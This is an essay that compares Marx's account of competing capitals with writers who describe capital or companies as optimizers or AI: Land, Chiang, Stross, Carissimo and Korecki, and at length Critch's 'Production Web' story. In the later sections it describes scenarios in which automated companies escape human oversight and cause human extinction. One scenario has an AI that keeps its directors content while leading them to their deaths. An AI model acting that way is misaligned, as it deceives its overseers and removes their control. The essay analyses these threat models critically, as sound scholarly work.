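Competition may even reward a capitalist for spreading ideas hostile to capital. Penguin, a commercial publisher, published the 1976 English translation of *Capital*, presumably because people would buy it. Newspapers are a mixed case, because they also sell space to advertisers. When the *Daily Herald*, a paper with close ties to the British labour movement, closed in 1964, it had about 4.7 million readers, nearly twice as many as *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* combined. Its readers were older and poorer than advertisers wanted.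 But the *Daily Mirror*, which also supported the Labour Party, was thriving. Advertisers were selecting for readers with money to spend, which is not the same as selecting for opinions that help capital.

Critics told Althusser that he had defined institutions by their functions and left no room for class struggle. In a reply that Pippa quotes, he said that his postscript put class struggle at the centre and that they had not read it carefully enough. This answers the charge that he thought schools must always succeed in producing obedient workers. But if teachers, pupils, governments and churches fight over what schools do, the outcome depends on who wins, and the fact that obedient workers are useful to capital no longer explains it.

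### Powers as well as limits

In *Making History* (1987), Alex Callinicos, a British political theorist and Trotskyist, tried to keep what was right on both sides of the dispute. Most participants had treated structure as a limit on what people can do, but Callinicos argued that it also gives them powers. He called these structural capacities, a term he borrowed from the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright. In 1842, for example, strikers in Lancashire stopped whole mills by pulling the plugs out of the steam boilers. They had this power because of where they worked. Hand-loom weavers, who worked at home, could not have stopped the trade this way however angry they were.

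On this view, an explanation of a strike has to include what the strikers' position allowed them to do, what they wanted and believed, and how they decided to act. Callinicos agreed with Elster that people act for reasons and that pointing out that something is useful to capital isn't enough to explain it. But he disagreed that we could describe individuals first and add structure afterwards. We cannot even say that someone is cashing a wage cheque without referring to banks and employers. He also held that a society's economic conflicts can produce a crisis without determining how it ends.

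This is sensible, but it predicts much less than Marx did about firms. We can be fairly confident that a weaver with average costs who is losing a shilling a day will change his methods or close. But we cannot predict from mill workers' power to stop production whether they will use it, or what they will ask for. In 1842, for example, some of the strikers wanted their old wages back and others wanted the vote.

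Not all of Althusser's defenders think he needed correcting. Viewpoint Magazine reports Warren Montag's view that structural causality was an attempt to understand the "determinate disorder of history", in which forces are always shifting but we can still study how they act on each other. This reading fits the essay on Russia very well, but the sentence about occupants much less well. It also means that structural causality no longer explains why people in the same position so often behave alike.

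Others defend the older claim. Baasch (2020) blamed French and English Marxists for decades of confusion over the word "bearer". In reply, *Marx's theatre of economic categories* (2021) argues that *Reading Capital* hardly uses the German word. It returns to Balibar's argument that nobody can make a class by adding individuals together. For example, independent weavers become a working class if they lose their looms, even though their number has not changed.

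Elster could have accepted this. He thought explanations must be given in terms of individuals, but he allowed them to mention relations between those individuals, and he treated class in this way himself. Olsen (2019), in *The Althusserian Controversy in Retrospect*, places the dispute within social ontology, the study of what societies consist of, and Balibar's example belongs there. It establishes that a class is more than the number of people in it, but doesn't explain how belonging to one leads a particular judge to convict a striker, or a particular teacher to praise obedience.

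## Capital described as an optimizer or an artificial intelligence

Althusser and Thompson disagreed about how much people's positions determine what they do, but neither supposed that capital could function without people. Since the 1990s, other writers have described capital as a goal-seeking system in its own right, and some have called it an artificial intelligence. Some of these writers use "capital" to mean the whole circuit of trade and industry, while others use it to mean the individual company.

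They share the idea that capital is an optimizer, a system that steers outcomes towards higher values of some measurable quantity. A chess program, for example, is one because it picks the moves that most improve its chance of winning. For capital, the quantity would be profit, or the total amount of capital.

### Nick Land's runaway circuit

Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, holds that capitalism is AI. The New World quotes a 1993 essay in which he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by something artificial and intelligent.

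In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) explains this claim in terms of feedback. Negative feedback keeps something steady, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl. Land thinks capitalism is a circuit of positive feedback between commerce and industry. For example, a mill owner sells cloth and spends the profit on better machines, which give him cheaper cloth to sell and give the machine-makers money to improve their own methods. Land writes that the process "grows in order to grow" and calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master".

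Much of Land's account is Marx's circuit M–C–M′ with more attention to machinery. Land agrees with Marx that capital exists only as many capitals, and he describes them as at war with each other in a passage reproduced in 421's *Nick Land*. But Marx expected workers to take over the machines, while Land expects the circuit to become increasingly automatic until it produces an intelligence that can discard people.

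Land also drops Marx's critique, which traced the capitalist's gain to unpaid labour. In Lê's interview *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, he says the transformation problem shows that the labour theory of value is inconsistent, and that the Austrian School of economics "completely closes the Marxist system". His essay *Teleoplexy* starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who explained growth by people's willingness to put resources into better tools instead of consuming them at once. On that account, capital can grow without exploitation. In an 1848 speech, Marx said he supported free trade only because it would hasten the revolution. Land quotes the speech with approval, but thinks capital already revolutionizes itself more thoroughly than any outside revolution could.

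It is hard to say what would count as evidence for Land's main claim, that capitalism is artificial intelligence. The post *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence* asks whether he means this as a definition, like "all bachelors are unmarried", or as something we learn from experience. It answers that if capitalism produces a superintelligent machine, this will reveal that capitalism was artificial intelligence from the start. But feudal society produced capitalism, and that doesn't mean feudalism was capitalism all along. A superintelligence built by companies would show that capitalism can produce AI, not that the two are identical. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study of Land's philosophy, accepts that he follows real tendencies in capitalism but doubts that capital is separating from human subjectivity in the way he celebrates.

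### Companies as runaway machines

Elon Musk warned that an AI told to pick strawberries might cover the Earth in strawberry fields, destroying civilization as a side effect. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang replied that corporations are already machines that pursue a goal without any check on whether it is a good one. The people in charge of a corporation can question its goal, he wrote, but capitalism doesn't reward them for doing so.

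Chiang wanted companies to recognize the consequences of what they do and behave better, without abandoning capitalism. Marx would have thought this too hopeful, since a company that reformed alone could lose business to one that had not.

Chiang also concluded that technologists' fear of superintelligent AI does not reflect a real threat, because they imagine it behaving like their own companies. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, objected that a likeness between two things is no evidence against either. Fusion power stations would resemble stars, but that does not mean nobody will build one. He agreed that companies and future AIs are both "non-human optimizers", and thought the likeness should make the worry easier to understand. Facebook "knows", through its employees, that people value time with their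 friends offline, but it has no incentive to act on this.

Alexander has the stronger argument here. Chiang found it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human and still fail to ask whether its goal was sensible. But his own account of corporations shows how this could happen, since a system can contain the knowledge that it is doing harm without that knowledge affecting what it does. Chiang's later position is easier to defend. In remarks quoted in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, he said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears of how capitalism will use technology against people.

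The writer Charles Stross (2018) called companies "very old, very slow AIs" in *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk he gave at a hackers' conference in Leipzig. He notes that a company has goals, is legally a person, and can replace any employee, including its chief executive. He compares it to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them.

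Stross argues that whether companies make beer, cars or insurance policies, they must also make money to avoid going bankrupt or being bought by a larger company. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with different final goals pursue the same means because those means are useful for almost any goal. The idea helps to explain why Marx could ignore what owners wanted. Robert Owen wanted schools and another owner might want a carriage, but both needed a profitable mill.

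Stross compares making money to breathing, which may be a better comparison than he intended. People must breathe to do anything else, but nobody tries to breathe as much as possible. Similarly, a company needs a minimum amount of revenue, and once it has that, it can pursue other things. This need comes close to a demand for as much profit as possible only where rivals keep raising the minimum. Stross himself says that real companies, unlike the paperclip maximizer, have several aims at once, including whatever the person currently in charge wants.

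### A will that executives are not free to change

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, in *Why We Fear AI* (2025), begin with fossil fuels. Although company boards decide how much oil to pump and the machinery seems to carry out their will, no executive or board member "is properly free to will otherwise", because shareholders replace executives whose profits disappoint, and a company with a falling profit rate loses its share of the market. They write that an oil well can extract oil as technology, but "must do so" as capital.

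Blix and Glimmer use this to explain why people fear AI. The cultural critic Mark Fisher argued that people find it almost impossible to imagine global capitalism without somebody in charge. Emily Bender and her colleagues similarly argued that people reading a chatbot's fluent text can't help imagining a mind behind it. Blix and Glimmer suspect that people combine the two illusions, imagining a mind inside the machine and giving it the one goal they have seen machines serve, endless gain. On this reading, the paperclip story is about tools used as capital, but the people who tell it blame the tool's intelligence.

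This adds to Marx an explanation of why a process without a mind would feel as if it had one. But it repeats one of his exaggerations, since some executives have considerable freedom, particularly in companies with high markups and patient shareholders. Blix and Glimmer fairly call their account of the fear a "suspicion", because they would need evidence such as interviews or surveys to show that people who fear AI are drawing on their experience of work. Even good evidence of this kind would not settle whether AI is dangerous, since a fear can come from past experience and still be justified.

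### A formal model

In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carissimo and Korecki of ETH Zurich express the comparison mathematically. They define Capital as a system made up of quantified value and whatever tries to maximize it. They borrow their terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward.

Capital in the model consists of small units, like pennies. Each unit allows whoever controls it to observe something and to do something, so the range of possible observations and actions grows with the amount of capital. A weaver with £100 can buy yarn, while one with £10,000 can also send a man to inspect mills in three towns and then buy one. Some actions generate new units, which is how Carissimo and Korecki represent surplus value. An agent of capital may be a person, a company or a nation. It controls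 a set of units, *U*, and tries to maximize

π<sub>U</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>x∈U</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> r<sub>x</sub><sup>t</sup>

Here r is what unit x gains at time t, and the sum runs over every unit in the set and all future times. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, determines the weight given to later gains. Suppose an owner can gain £100 in one year or £150 in three. If γ is 0.9, these are worth £90 and about £109 to him now, so he waits. If γ is 0.7, they are worth £70 and about £51, so he takes the quick gain.

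An agent may choose its actions by calculation or by other means, such as following an ethical principle. Carissimo and Korecki count every method that works on quantities as a form of optimization. Capital is then artificially intelligent to the extent that it makes its choices by such methods. A fund that trades by algorithm makes capital more artificially intelligent in this sense, while an owner who keeps employing an old spinner out of loyalty makes it less so.

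This improves on Land's all-or-nothing claim by making it a matter of degree, but Carissimo and Korecki give no way to measure the degree. It also isn't clear that we would learn much about intelligence from the proportion. A weaver who sets his price by always adding a fifth to his costs is working with numbers and may still be losing money, while a shrewd owner may do well by instinct. Carissimo and Korecki also report no empirical test of the model, and suggest that later work could compare it with economic crises and large transfers of wealth.

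They add the qualification that maximizing capital is "ill-defined" in an open system, where new possibilities appear and some old ones disappear for good. A cotton merchant in 1760 could not have compared plans that involved railways, and a fishing company that catches the last breeding fish makes later catches impossible. An agent can therefore pursue more capital even if there is no maximum to reach.

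The formula has a similar problem even without surprises. If the master spinner's gains grow by 20% a year and γ is 0.9, each year's discounted gain is 8% larger than the last, so the sum is infinite. The sum is also infinite if the gains grow by 15%, so the formula doesn't rank the faster growth higher, although any owner would prefer it.

### One planner and many firms

The formula gives each agent a goal for its own capital, not for the total. An invented cloth trade shows why this difference matters a good deal. A bale costs £8 to make. At £20 a bale nobody buys, and the price has to fall by £1 for every 100 bales the trade sells. In the first case, one planner owns all the mills. In the second, independent firms own them, and each chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the others produce.

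| Independent owners | Bales made by each | Price | Profit of each | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the planner) | 600 | £14 | £3,600 | £3,600 |
| 2 | 400 | £12 | £1,600 | £3,200 |
| 5 | 200 | £10 | £400 | £2,000 |
| 11 | 100 | £9 | £100 | £1,100 |

Two firms could match the planner by making 300 bales each and earn £1,800 each. But if one of them makes 400, the price falls to £13, and it earns £2,000 while its rival earns £1,500. The first firm gains £200 and the second loses £300, but only the second bears that loss. Every firm in the table is maximizing its own profit, and the more firms there are, the smaller their total profit.

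As the number of firms grows, output approaches 1,200 bales and the price approaches £8, at which nobody makes a profit. Buyers and sellers together gain the most at that output, because the mills make every bale that somebody values at more than its cost. Judging by where the trade is heading, its goal would seem to be cheap cloth rather than profit. The calculation leaves out harm to anyone else, such as spinners who work too long, so it does not show that the result is good for everybody.

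Even if capital aims at growth rather than profit, a planner with that aim would have far more money for it than the competing firms. The planner has £3,600 a year to invest, and the eleven firms have £1,100 between them. Rivalry does make the goal harder to give up, since the planner, like the single world firm, could stop investing without risk. Competition therefore gives many owners the same kind of goal but makes them worse at achieving it together. An economy like this contains many optimizers, so calling it a single one is misleading.

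### Planning, selection and recovery from disturbance

Alexander counts evolution as an optimizer because it keeps producing organisms that reproduce well, even though it doesn't plan ahead as a chess program does. The definition doesn't require planning, but planning affects what an optimizer can achieve. Suppose a new method would lose £1,000 a year for five years and then earn £5,000 a year. A planner can see that the method is worth adopting, but under selection alone, every firm that tried it would close before the profits arrived.

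Real economies do better than this because investors also plan. Stross mentions Uber, which subsidized its drivers for years to put other taxi firms out of business. Companies and banks make plans, and competition then selects among them. Nobody plans for the total amount of capital, so people have some foresight about particular ventures but very little about their combined effect.

Another test of an optimizer is whether it still reaches its goal when something gets in the way. Mill owners passed this test when they responded to the Factory Acts by speeding up their machines. A trade can also survive the loss of any one owner, since somebody else will supply his customers. But in each case particular people saw a chance to profit and took it, so this is stronger evidence that the owners are optimizers than that capital is one.

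Some disturbances get worse instead of correcting themselves, because the positive feedback Land describes works just as well downwards as upwards. Suppose a company owns £100 of shares and owes £80, and its lenders require its debt to stay at or below 80% of what it owns. If share prices fall by 5%, its shares are worth £95 and its debt is 84% of that. To get back to 80%, it must sell £20 of shares, over a fifth of what it holds, and use the money to repay debt. If many companies do this at once, prices fall further and all of them have to sell again.

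### Crises and the destruction of capital

Marx thought a crisis of this kind also had a function, even though it looks like a failure for a system whose goal is more capital. In volume 3 of *Capital*, he described crises as violent eruptions that restore a disturbed balance for a time. For example, a mill that cost £15,000 and earns £600 a year returns 4%. If its owner goes bankrupt and somebody buys it for £5,000, the same £600 is a 12% return, and the new owner may find it worth investing again.

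But the first owner has lost his £15,000, and the spinners may have spent a year without wages. A single planner who owned every mill could have valued this one at £5,000 in his books and kept it running. A competitive economy may be able to correct certain mistakes only through bankruptcy, which is a weakness in an optimizer rather than a sign of hidden efficiency.

Carissimo and Korecki describe a crisis as a failure of the system to maintain itself, and suggest that letting the system "die" might help it to learn. Their mathematics cannot represent either event, because they define accumulated capital as the sum of all gains and write every gain as a non-negative whole number of the smallest unit. The total can therefore stop growing but can never fall. They would have to allow for losses before they could test the model against crises, as they want to.

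Land avoids the problem by counting destruction as part of the process. He writes that the "auto-destruction of capitalism is what capitalism is". New firms often grow by destroying old ones, as power looms destroyed hand-loom weaving. But if a boom and a slump both confirm that capital is enlarging itself, no event could count against the claim, and we can't use it to predict which of them to expect.

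### How strong an optimizer a company is

People who worry about superintelligent AI may answer that companies are far too weak to be a useful comparison. People do a company's thinking, on their own and in meetings. A company can put 10,000 people on a problem, but if none of them can see the solution, another 10,000 like them may not help. It also can't copy its best engineer, and it can miss easy profits, as the Indian textile firms did. Companies also often don't last long. Stross reports that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20, though some of those companies presumably merged with others rather than failed.

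A company also depends on people who may refuse to cooperate. Its engineers can tell a newspaper what it is doing, and its drivers can strike. An AI that needed no employees would not face this restraint, and it might find plans that no human could follow. Alexander warns that taking the comparison too far "will carry you off a cliff", and differences like these seem to support that warning.

One reply is that markets are more intelligent than the companies in them. Carissimo and Korecki argue that an economy, like an AI, processes far more information than any of its members could. When a drought raises the price of cotton, for example, buyers use less of it even if they have never heard of the drought. This ability is impressive but narrow. A higher price gives buyers a reason to economize, but someone still has to invent a better loom or work out how to get around a law.

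A weak optimizer can do great harm if it has enough time and reach. Stross treats car makers, oil companies and road builders as one system, and points out that road accidents kill around one and a quarter million people a year. Not all of these deaths can be attributed to the industry's pursuit of profit, because some accidents would happen under any economic system and many people want cars for good reasons. But the example does show that an activity can kill on this scale for decades without superhuman intelligence, and without any of the companies involved aiming to kill anyone.

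The gap between companies and AI may also shrink. Stross noted that companies were automating their work faster and faster, and Carissimo and Korecki say that a fully automated Capital, no longer dependent on people, is not impossible. The comparison would then be literal. A company run by AI systems cleverer than any person would have the abilities that existing companies lack, and Chiang's advice to worry about companies instead of AI would be little use.

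### Owners, workers and the law

The optimizer description can also make it hard to see who gains. Stross writes that "we humans" live in a world shaped by the needs of corporations, as if all humans were in the same position. But he also says that companies maximize the return to shareholders, who are human too. To a large shareholder, a company that cuts wages to raise its dividend is not out of control. The paperclip story has no equivalent of this shareholder, because no owner receives the paperclips.

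Blix and Glimmer pay more attention to how people in different positions experience the drive for profit. A chief executive may experience it as his own will. An AI researcher who could lose her job for discussing risks openly is likely to experience it as a threat, although she owes her income and status to the same technology. Many people with menial jobs experience it simply as the opposite of freedom. This is close to Marx's view that competition affects owners and workers differently. Blix and Glimmer show that one can describe capital as a will without a person behind it and still account for class.

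The formal model represents one side of class. An agent's power depends on the number of units it controls, so someone with £1 million has a hundred times the agency of someone with £10,000. But a spinner who owns nothing controls no units, so he is not an agent and can appear only as part of the environment. Carissimo and Korecki say that actions generate new capital but don't say whose work produces it, which is the question Marx's theory of surplus value was meant to answer.

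People who describe capital as an optimizer could reply that every model leaves something out, as Marx left out the kindness of owners. That is a reasonable defense when explaining how capital moves between industries, but a poor one when asking whether anybody could stop the process, because workers who own no capital can still strike or vote.

Another difference is that a company depends on law for its existence, whereas an AI that escaped from its makers would not depend on anything similar. British companies could register as separate legal persons from 1844 because an Act of Parliament allowed it, and they need courts to enforce their contracts. The law also helps to set their goals, as it did for the trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme.

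Even Land accepts that governments contained capitalism for centuries, which counts against the view that mankind is merely its host. He told Lê that ordinary property exists by permission of a political authority, and that China was extremely good at preventing capitalism for a long time. He thinks capitalism first escaped in northern Italy, because rival city-states could not agree to stop it and each wanted the engineers who might give it an advantage over the others. Lê suggested that communism, fascism and social democracy are all attempts to build a "friendly AI", in that each tries to make capital serve some human purpose. Land agreed that opposing capitalism and making AI safe are at least strongly analogous, though he regrets both kinds of restraint.

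Stross would answer that the law is a weaker restraint than it looks, because companies influence the people who make and enforce it. His example is Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon who became head of the American agency that regulates it. English mill owners had a similar advantage when they sat as magistrates. Stross also thinks that laws arrive too late when technology changes quickly. The European rule requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies, small files that can track them, appeared in 2011, when companies already had other ways of tracking people online. Parliament was also slow to stop the relay system, but its rule was still useful because the mills still ran on fixed shifts.

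## Comparison with agent-agnostic accounts of AI catastrophe

Stross thought that laws arrive too late when companies change quickly. In March 2021 Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It describes how companies might change so much faster than the law that everybody dies, although no person, company or machine sets out to kill anyone. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful AI systems or organizations instead of a single dominant one.

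### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and he hurries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because the leaders and followers can change places several times and the group still arrives at the same restaurant.

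When a group is walking to a restaurant, it can be harder to keep one person away than to persuade everyone to eat somewhere else. The Staffordshire potters likewise asked Parliament to limit working hours across their whole trade. But a potter who shortened hours alone would have lengthened them again because he was losing money, whereas the walker rejoins the group because he wants company.

Critch took some of his vocabulary from sociology, where a "field" is a social space whose structure explains what people want and do. He wrote that "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs". Pierre Bourdieu, who had read Marx closely, contributed much to sociological field theory, but Critch's post does not mention Marx.

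Critch did cite *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander. Alexander took the name Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed their children, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for situations that everybody hates but keeps going. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter that costs $300 a month would stop a farm's waste. If every farm runs one, each earns $700, but a farmer who switches his off earns $999 and leaves the others with $699. This has the same form as the potters' problem. Critch added the claim that different agents can take over different steps without changing the result.

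### The Production Web

The main story in Critch's post runs as follows.

1. Researchers publish a new planning algorithm, and technology companies use it to make "management assistant" software. The software studies a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can direct their staff without them.
2. Companies that do not automate their management fall behind, so the others automate too.
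3. The most automated companies, in trades such as construction, materials and electricity, deal increasingly with each other. With robot factories that can build almost anything, they no longer need supplies from outside this "production web".
4. One company develops an engineering assistant that improves the management software. Within a few years, robots and software have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
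5. Goods become very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Courts see low prices and find no harm to consumers.
6. People finally realize that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies and cannot stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

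Critch told the story three times with different details.

| Version | What companies automate first | Banks | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management, then engineering | Companies stop using them | Cannot follow what companies are doing |
| 1b | Engineering, then management | As in 1a | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management, then engineering | Some automate and keep the companies' business | Demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the others give way or lose influence |

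In version 1c, some people ask their governments to shut the web down. The governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so they do nothing. In every version, competition pushes companies towards more automation, people lose control, and humanity dies out.

In one of Critch's faster-moving stories, two countries deter each other by threatening total retaliation, and a faulty warning system sets off a war that kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether a machine launches the weapons or an officer does so under orders to trust the machine. The process here is the exchange of threats, so a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) need not involve a market.

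The three versions explain what Critch means by robustness, but they are not evidence that a real economy would behave this way, because he chose each ending. He could as easily have written one in which a government breaks up the companies at step three. To show that the process is robust, Critch would need evidence that the pressure to automate usually persists despite attempts to stop it.

Critch did say where to look for such evidence. A robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it going, as a thermostat keeps a room warm. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure, which favours faster production methods and eliminates slower ones, including those that rely on people. Critch warned readers not to treat such a process as a person. He sketched a definition under which a RAAP could count as an agent, but advised against using it because it would confuse more than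 it helped. He was more cautious here than Land, and he avoided most of the problems raised by Marx's "automatic subject".

### The two accounts side by side

| | Marx's competing capitals | Critch's Production Web |
|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Rivals with lower costs bring down the price | Automated rivals work faster and more cheaply |
| Who can replace whom | One capitalist can replace another, but capitalists still need workers | Software and robots can replace managers, engineers, bankers and workers |
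| Control loop | Firms with high costs lose money and close, while profitable firms reinvest and grow | Competition favours faster processes and eliminates slower ones |
| What counts as failure | Exploitation and overwork for workers, and crises and a falling rate of profit for capital | People lose control of the economy and then die |
| Remedy | Laws that bind every owner, and eventually common ownership | AI systems that strongly oppose human extinction, weaker competition, and better ways to cooperate |

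Competition exerts much the same pressure in both accounts. In step two of the story, a company that keeps its human managers is in the same position as Marx's weaver who keeps his hand loom. Critch's loop also depends on selection among firms, which can be slow.

Marx and Critch disagree more about who is replaceable. For Marx, a capitalist can die and his heir can take over the mill, but somebody has to own it and somebody else has to work in it. In Critch's account, software could also take over the capitalist's role. A management program that hires, fires and invests would carry out the capitalist's functions whether or not it was conscious.

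Critch's remedy is fairly close to the Factory Acts. He wants to reduce competitive pressure to "a more tolerable level", but says people still have to work out what that means in each industry. Parliament tried several limits on working hours before it settled on one that inspectors could enforce. It could experiment because bad limits wore people out but didn't make later laws impossible, whereas a government in Critch's story might not get a second attempt.

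Critch also thinks some RAAPs are good. Safe nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers, for example, rely on routines that keep working when the staff change. Marx expected common ownership to replace competition, whereas Critch would keep competition and surround it with better institutions.

### Whether capital can do without workers

In Marx's theory, surplus value comes only from labour, so capital cannot exist without workers. The companies in Critch's story dismiss their workers and keep growing. Either Marx was wrong about what profit requires, or these companies are no longer capital in his sense.

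Marx came closest to imagining a workerless economy in the *Grundrisse*, in pages from 1858 known as *The Fragment on Machines*. They describe an "automatic system of machinery" in which workers are only "conscious linkages". Eventually the human being steps aside and acts as "watchman and regulator". Employers reach this point by dividing a job into simpler and simpler operations until a machine can perform them. *Marx against Marx*, a critical reading from 2019, calls the fragment's title "regrettable" because Marx was writing about machines joined into a single system, not standalone tools. Critch's production web extends such a system from a factory to a whole economy.

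Marx held that a machine can increase the value of a product in only two ways. It passes on the value of the labour that people spent making it, and it makes workers more productive, so that they spend less of the day producing the equivalent of their wages and more of it on surplus labour. If there are no workers, the machine can add value only in the first way.

Marx argued in chapter 15 of volume 3 of *Capital* that two workers who each work twelve hours cannot produce as much surplus value as 24 workers who each give two hours of surplus labour. Even if the two needed nothing to live on, they could supply at most 24 hours of surplus labour, while the larger group supplies 48. An owner who keeps replacing workers with machines may increase his own profit, but if all owners do so, they eventually reduce the surplus they share.

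Marx called capital "the moving contradiction" because it reduces labour time to a minimum while still measuring wealth by labour time. He thought that once science and machinery had become the main source of wealth, "production based on exchange value breaks down". The workers would then take over the surplus, and everyone would have more free time. He added that machinery would still be useful once it was no longer capital.

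Heinrich, in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, argues that this prediction rests on misconceptions that Marx later overcame. Marx's later answer to Quesnay, that an owner cares only about the surplus in each article, suggests what one of them was. During the nineteenth century, British cotton mills needed less and less labour per pound of yarn, yet they employed far more people at its end than at its beginning. Capital can therefore save labour on every article indefinitely without running out of workers. The difficulty arises only if total employment falls towards zero.

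Suppose several farms in the corn economy replace their last workers with machines that run on corn. Each farm uses 80 quarters a year for seed, fuel and new machines, which it buys from other automated firms, and harvests 100, or 25% more than it used. Nobody has added any labour, so on Marx's theory the 100 quarters are worth the same as the 80 were. If corn starts at £1 a quarter, its price falls to 16s. after one harvest and to about 2s. after ten. By then a farm that reinvests everything has over nine times as much corn, but the corn's total value is unchanged.

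Suppose another farm has older machines and uses 90 quarters to grow 100. In the first year it spends £90 and sells its crop for £80, so it loses £10, while the better farms break even. It must get newer machines or close. So competition can threaten a firm with ruin in an economy that has no workers and, by Marx's measure, no surplus value.

None of the six premises about cost-cutting and accumulation refers to workers. Automation even removes one limit on accumulation, because a weaver whose looms run unattended can use as many as he can buy.

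The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev argued around 1900 that owners could make a profit in a fully automated economy. Most economists would agree and measure the farms' profit by the extra corn. A Marxist can reply that this would no longer be capitalism. That may be right as a matter of definition, but the competition would be just as dangerous to anyone who needed the farmland for food.

Some Marxists have taken this possibility seriously. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff apply Marx's categories to AI. Dyer-Witheford's earlier book *Cyber-Marx* had hardly mentioned AI, according to *The Rise of AI-Capitalism* in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. *Inhuman Power* argues against left accelerationists, who hope to speed up automation and turn it to socialist ends, and against Italian theorists who saw the growth of shared knowledge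 as a source of independence for workers.

Khreiche's *Book Review* reports that the third chapter of *Inhuman Power* considers machines with general intelligence against the background of a human "surplus species". Marx used "surplus population" for workers whom capitalists do not currently need but may hire in the next boom. In this case all of humanity would be surplus, and no later boom would bring their jobs back. According to the book's blurb on AbeBooks, AI on its present course will either "render humanity obsolete" or leave a species of transhumans working for wages until the end of the universe, and only a communist revolution can prevent this.

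Capital could also exist without humans in a way that keeps Marx's theory of value. Marx defined wage workers partly by their social position, which a machine could in principle share. Suppose a machine could do any human job, belonged to nobody, and had to earn the money for its electricity and repairs. If six hours' work a day covered these costs and it worked for 24, it would supply 18 hours of surplus labour. Marx assumed that workers were human, but this machine seems to meet the rest of his definition.

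However, competition gives companies no reason to create such a worker. A company that owns a machine keeps everything the machine produces. If it freed the machine, it would have to pay it wages. The AI systems in Critch's story belong to companies, at least at first, so in Marx's terms they are constant capital. A workerless economy would more likely resemble the corn farms than a labour market for machines.

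### Whether the failure lies in competition or in the machines

Several AI researchers objected in the comments under Critch's post that he was blaming competition for a failure of the machines. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the management assistants do not serve the people who use them. This is the ordinary alignment problem of getting an AI to do what its owner or user wants, and it would arise even if there were only one AI.

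Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, developed the point. He argued that a company run by an aligned AI would also automate, trade quickly and produce as cheaply as possible, but would then pay its profits to its shareholders, who would presumably spend some of them on food and breathable air. He also asked why a loyal AI chief executive would not just tell the board what was happening.

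Critch answered that the board would already have told it not to. At first the AI would meet the directors regularly to check that they approved of its decisions. These meetings would slow the company down, and rivals that dropped theirs would get ahead. The AI might warn the directors that it would serve them less well without the meetings, but they would tell it to go ahead without them anyway, while every board wished that the others would stop.

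He also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks, because small faults add up. For example, an AI with a 99.99% chance of doing what the board would want in each decision has only about a 37% chance of doing so in all of 10,000 independent decisions.

Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its directors content while leading them towards their deaths is a central example of misalignment. He was right, but Critch had explained why directors might knowingly tolerate it, which a purely technical account leaves out. Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for an alignment newsletter, concluded that the story needs both failures and that fixing either one would make it much less plausible, and Critch agreed.

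Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by poisoning a river its shareholders drink from. Someone who owns shares in two rival companies may lose money when one ruins the other. Marx's theory suggests a further problem, because a company aligned with its shareholders would owe nothing to people who own no shares. In an automated economy, a person with only labour to sell would find no buyer. Christiano accepted that the present economy serves owners and managers better than the typical worker, but did not see how this supported Critch's story about companies failing their shareholders.

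### How much human needs would cost

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how quickly owners who spent money on people would lose out to competitors. Critch feared that organizations that want only to acquire more resources would outcompete those that also want other things, such as good relationships with their children. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99% of their income and he saved 95%, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000 times larger.

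The fall is smaller on the simplest assumption, that wealth grows in proportion to the share of income people save.

| Share of income saved | Growth in own wealth | Share of world wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100% |
| 95% | about 6,900 times | 69% |
| 50% | about 105 times | about 1% |

Christiano's argument is therefore strong if human needs take a few per cent of income, and much weaker if they take half. Someone who saves only half would still become about 105 times richer. He would be in danger only if a smaller share left him unable to protect what he had, or if companies below a minimum size could not survive. Marx relied on such a minimum, one that rises over time, when he argued that owners must accumulate. Christiano allowed for the first danger, since he thought competition would do the most harm through war or insecure property.

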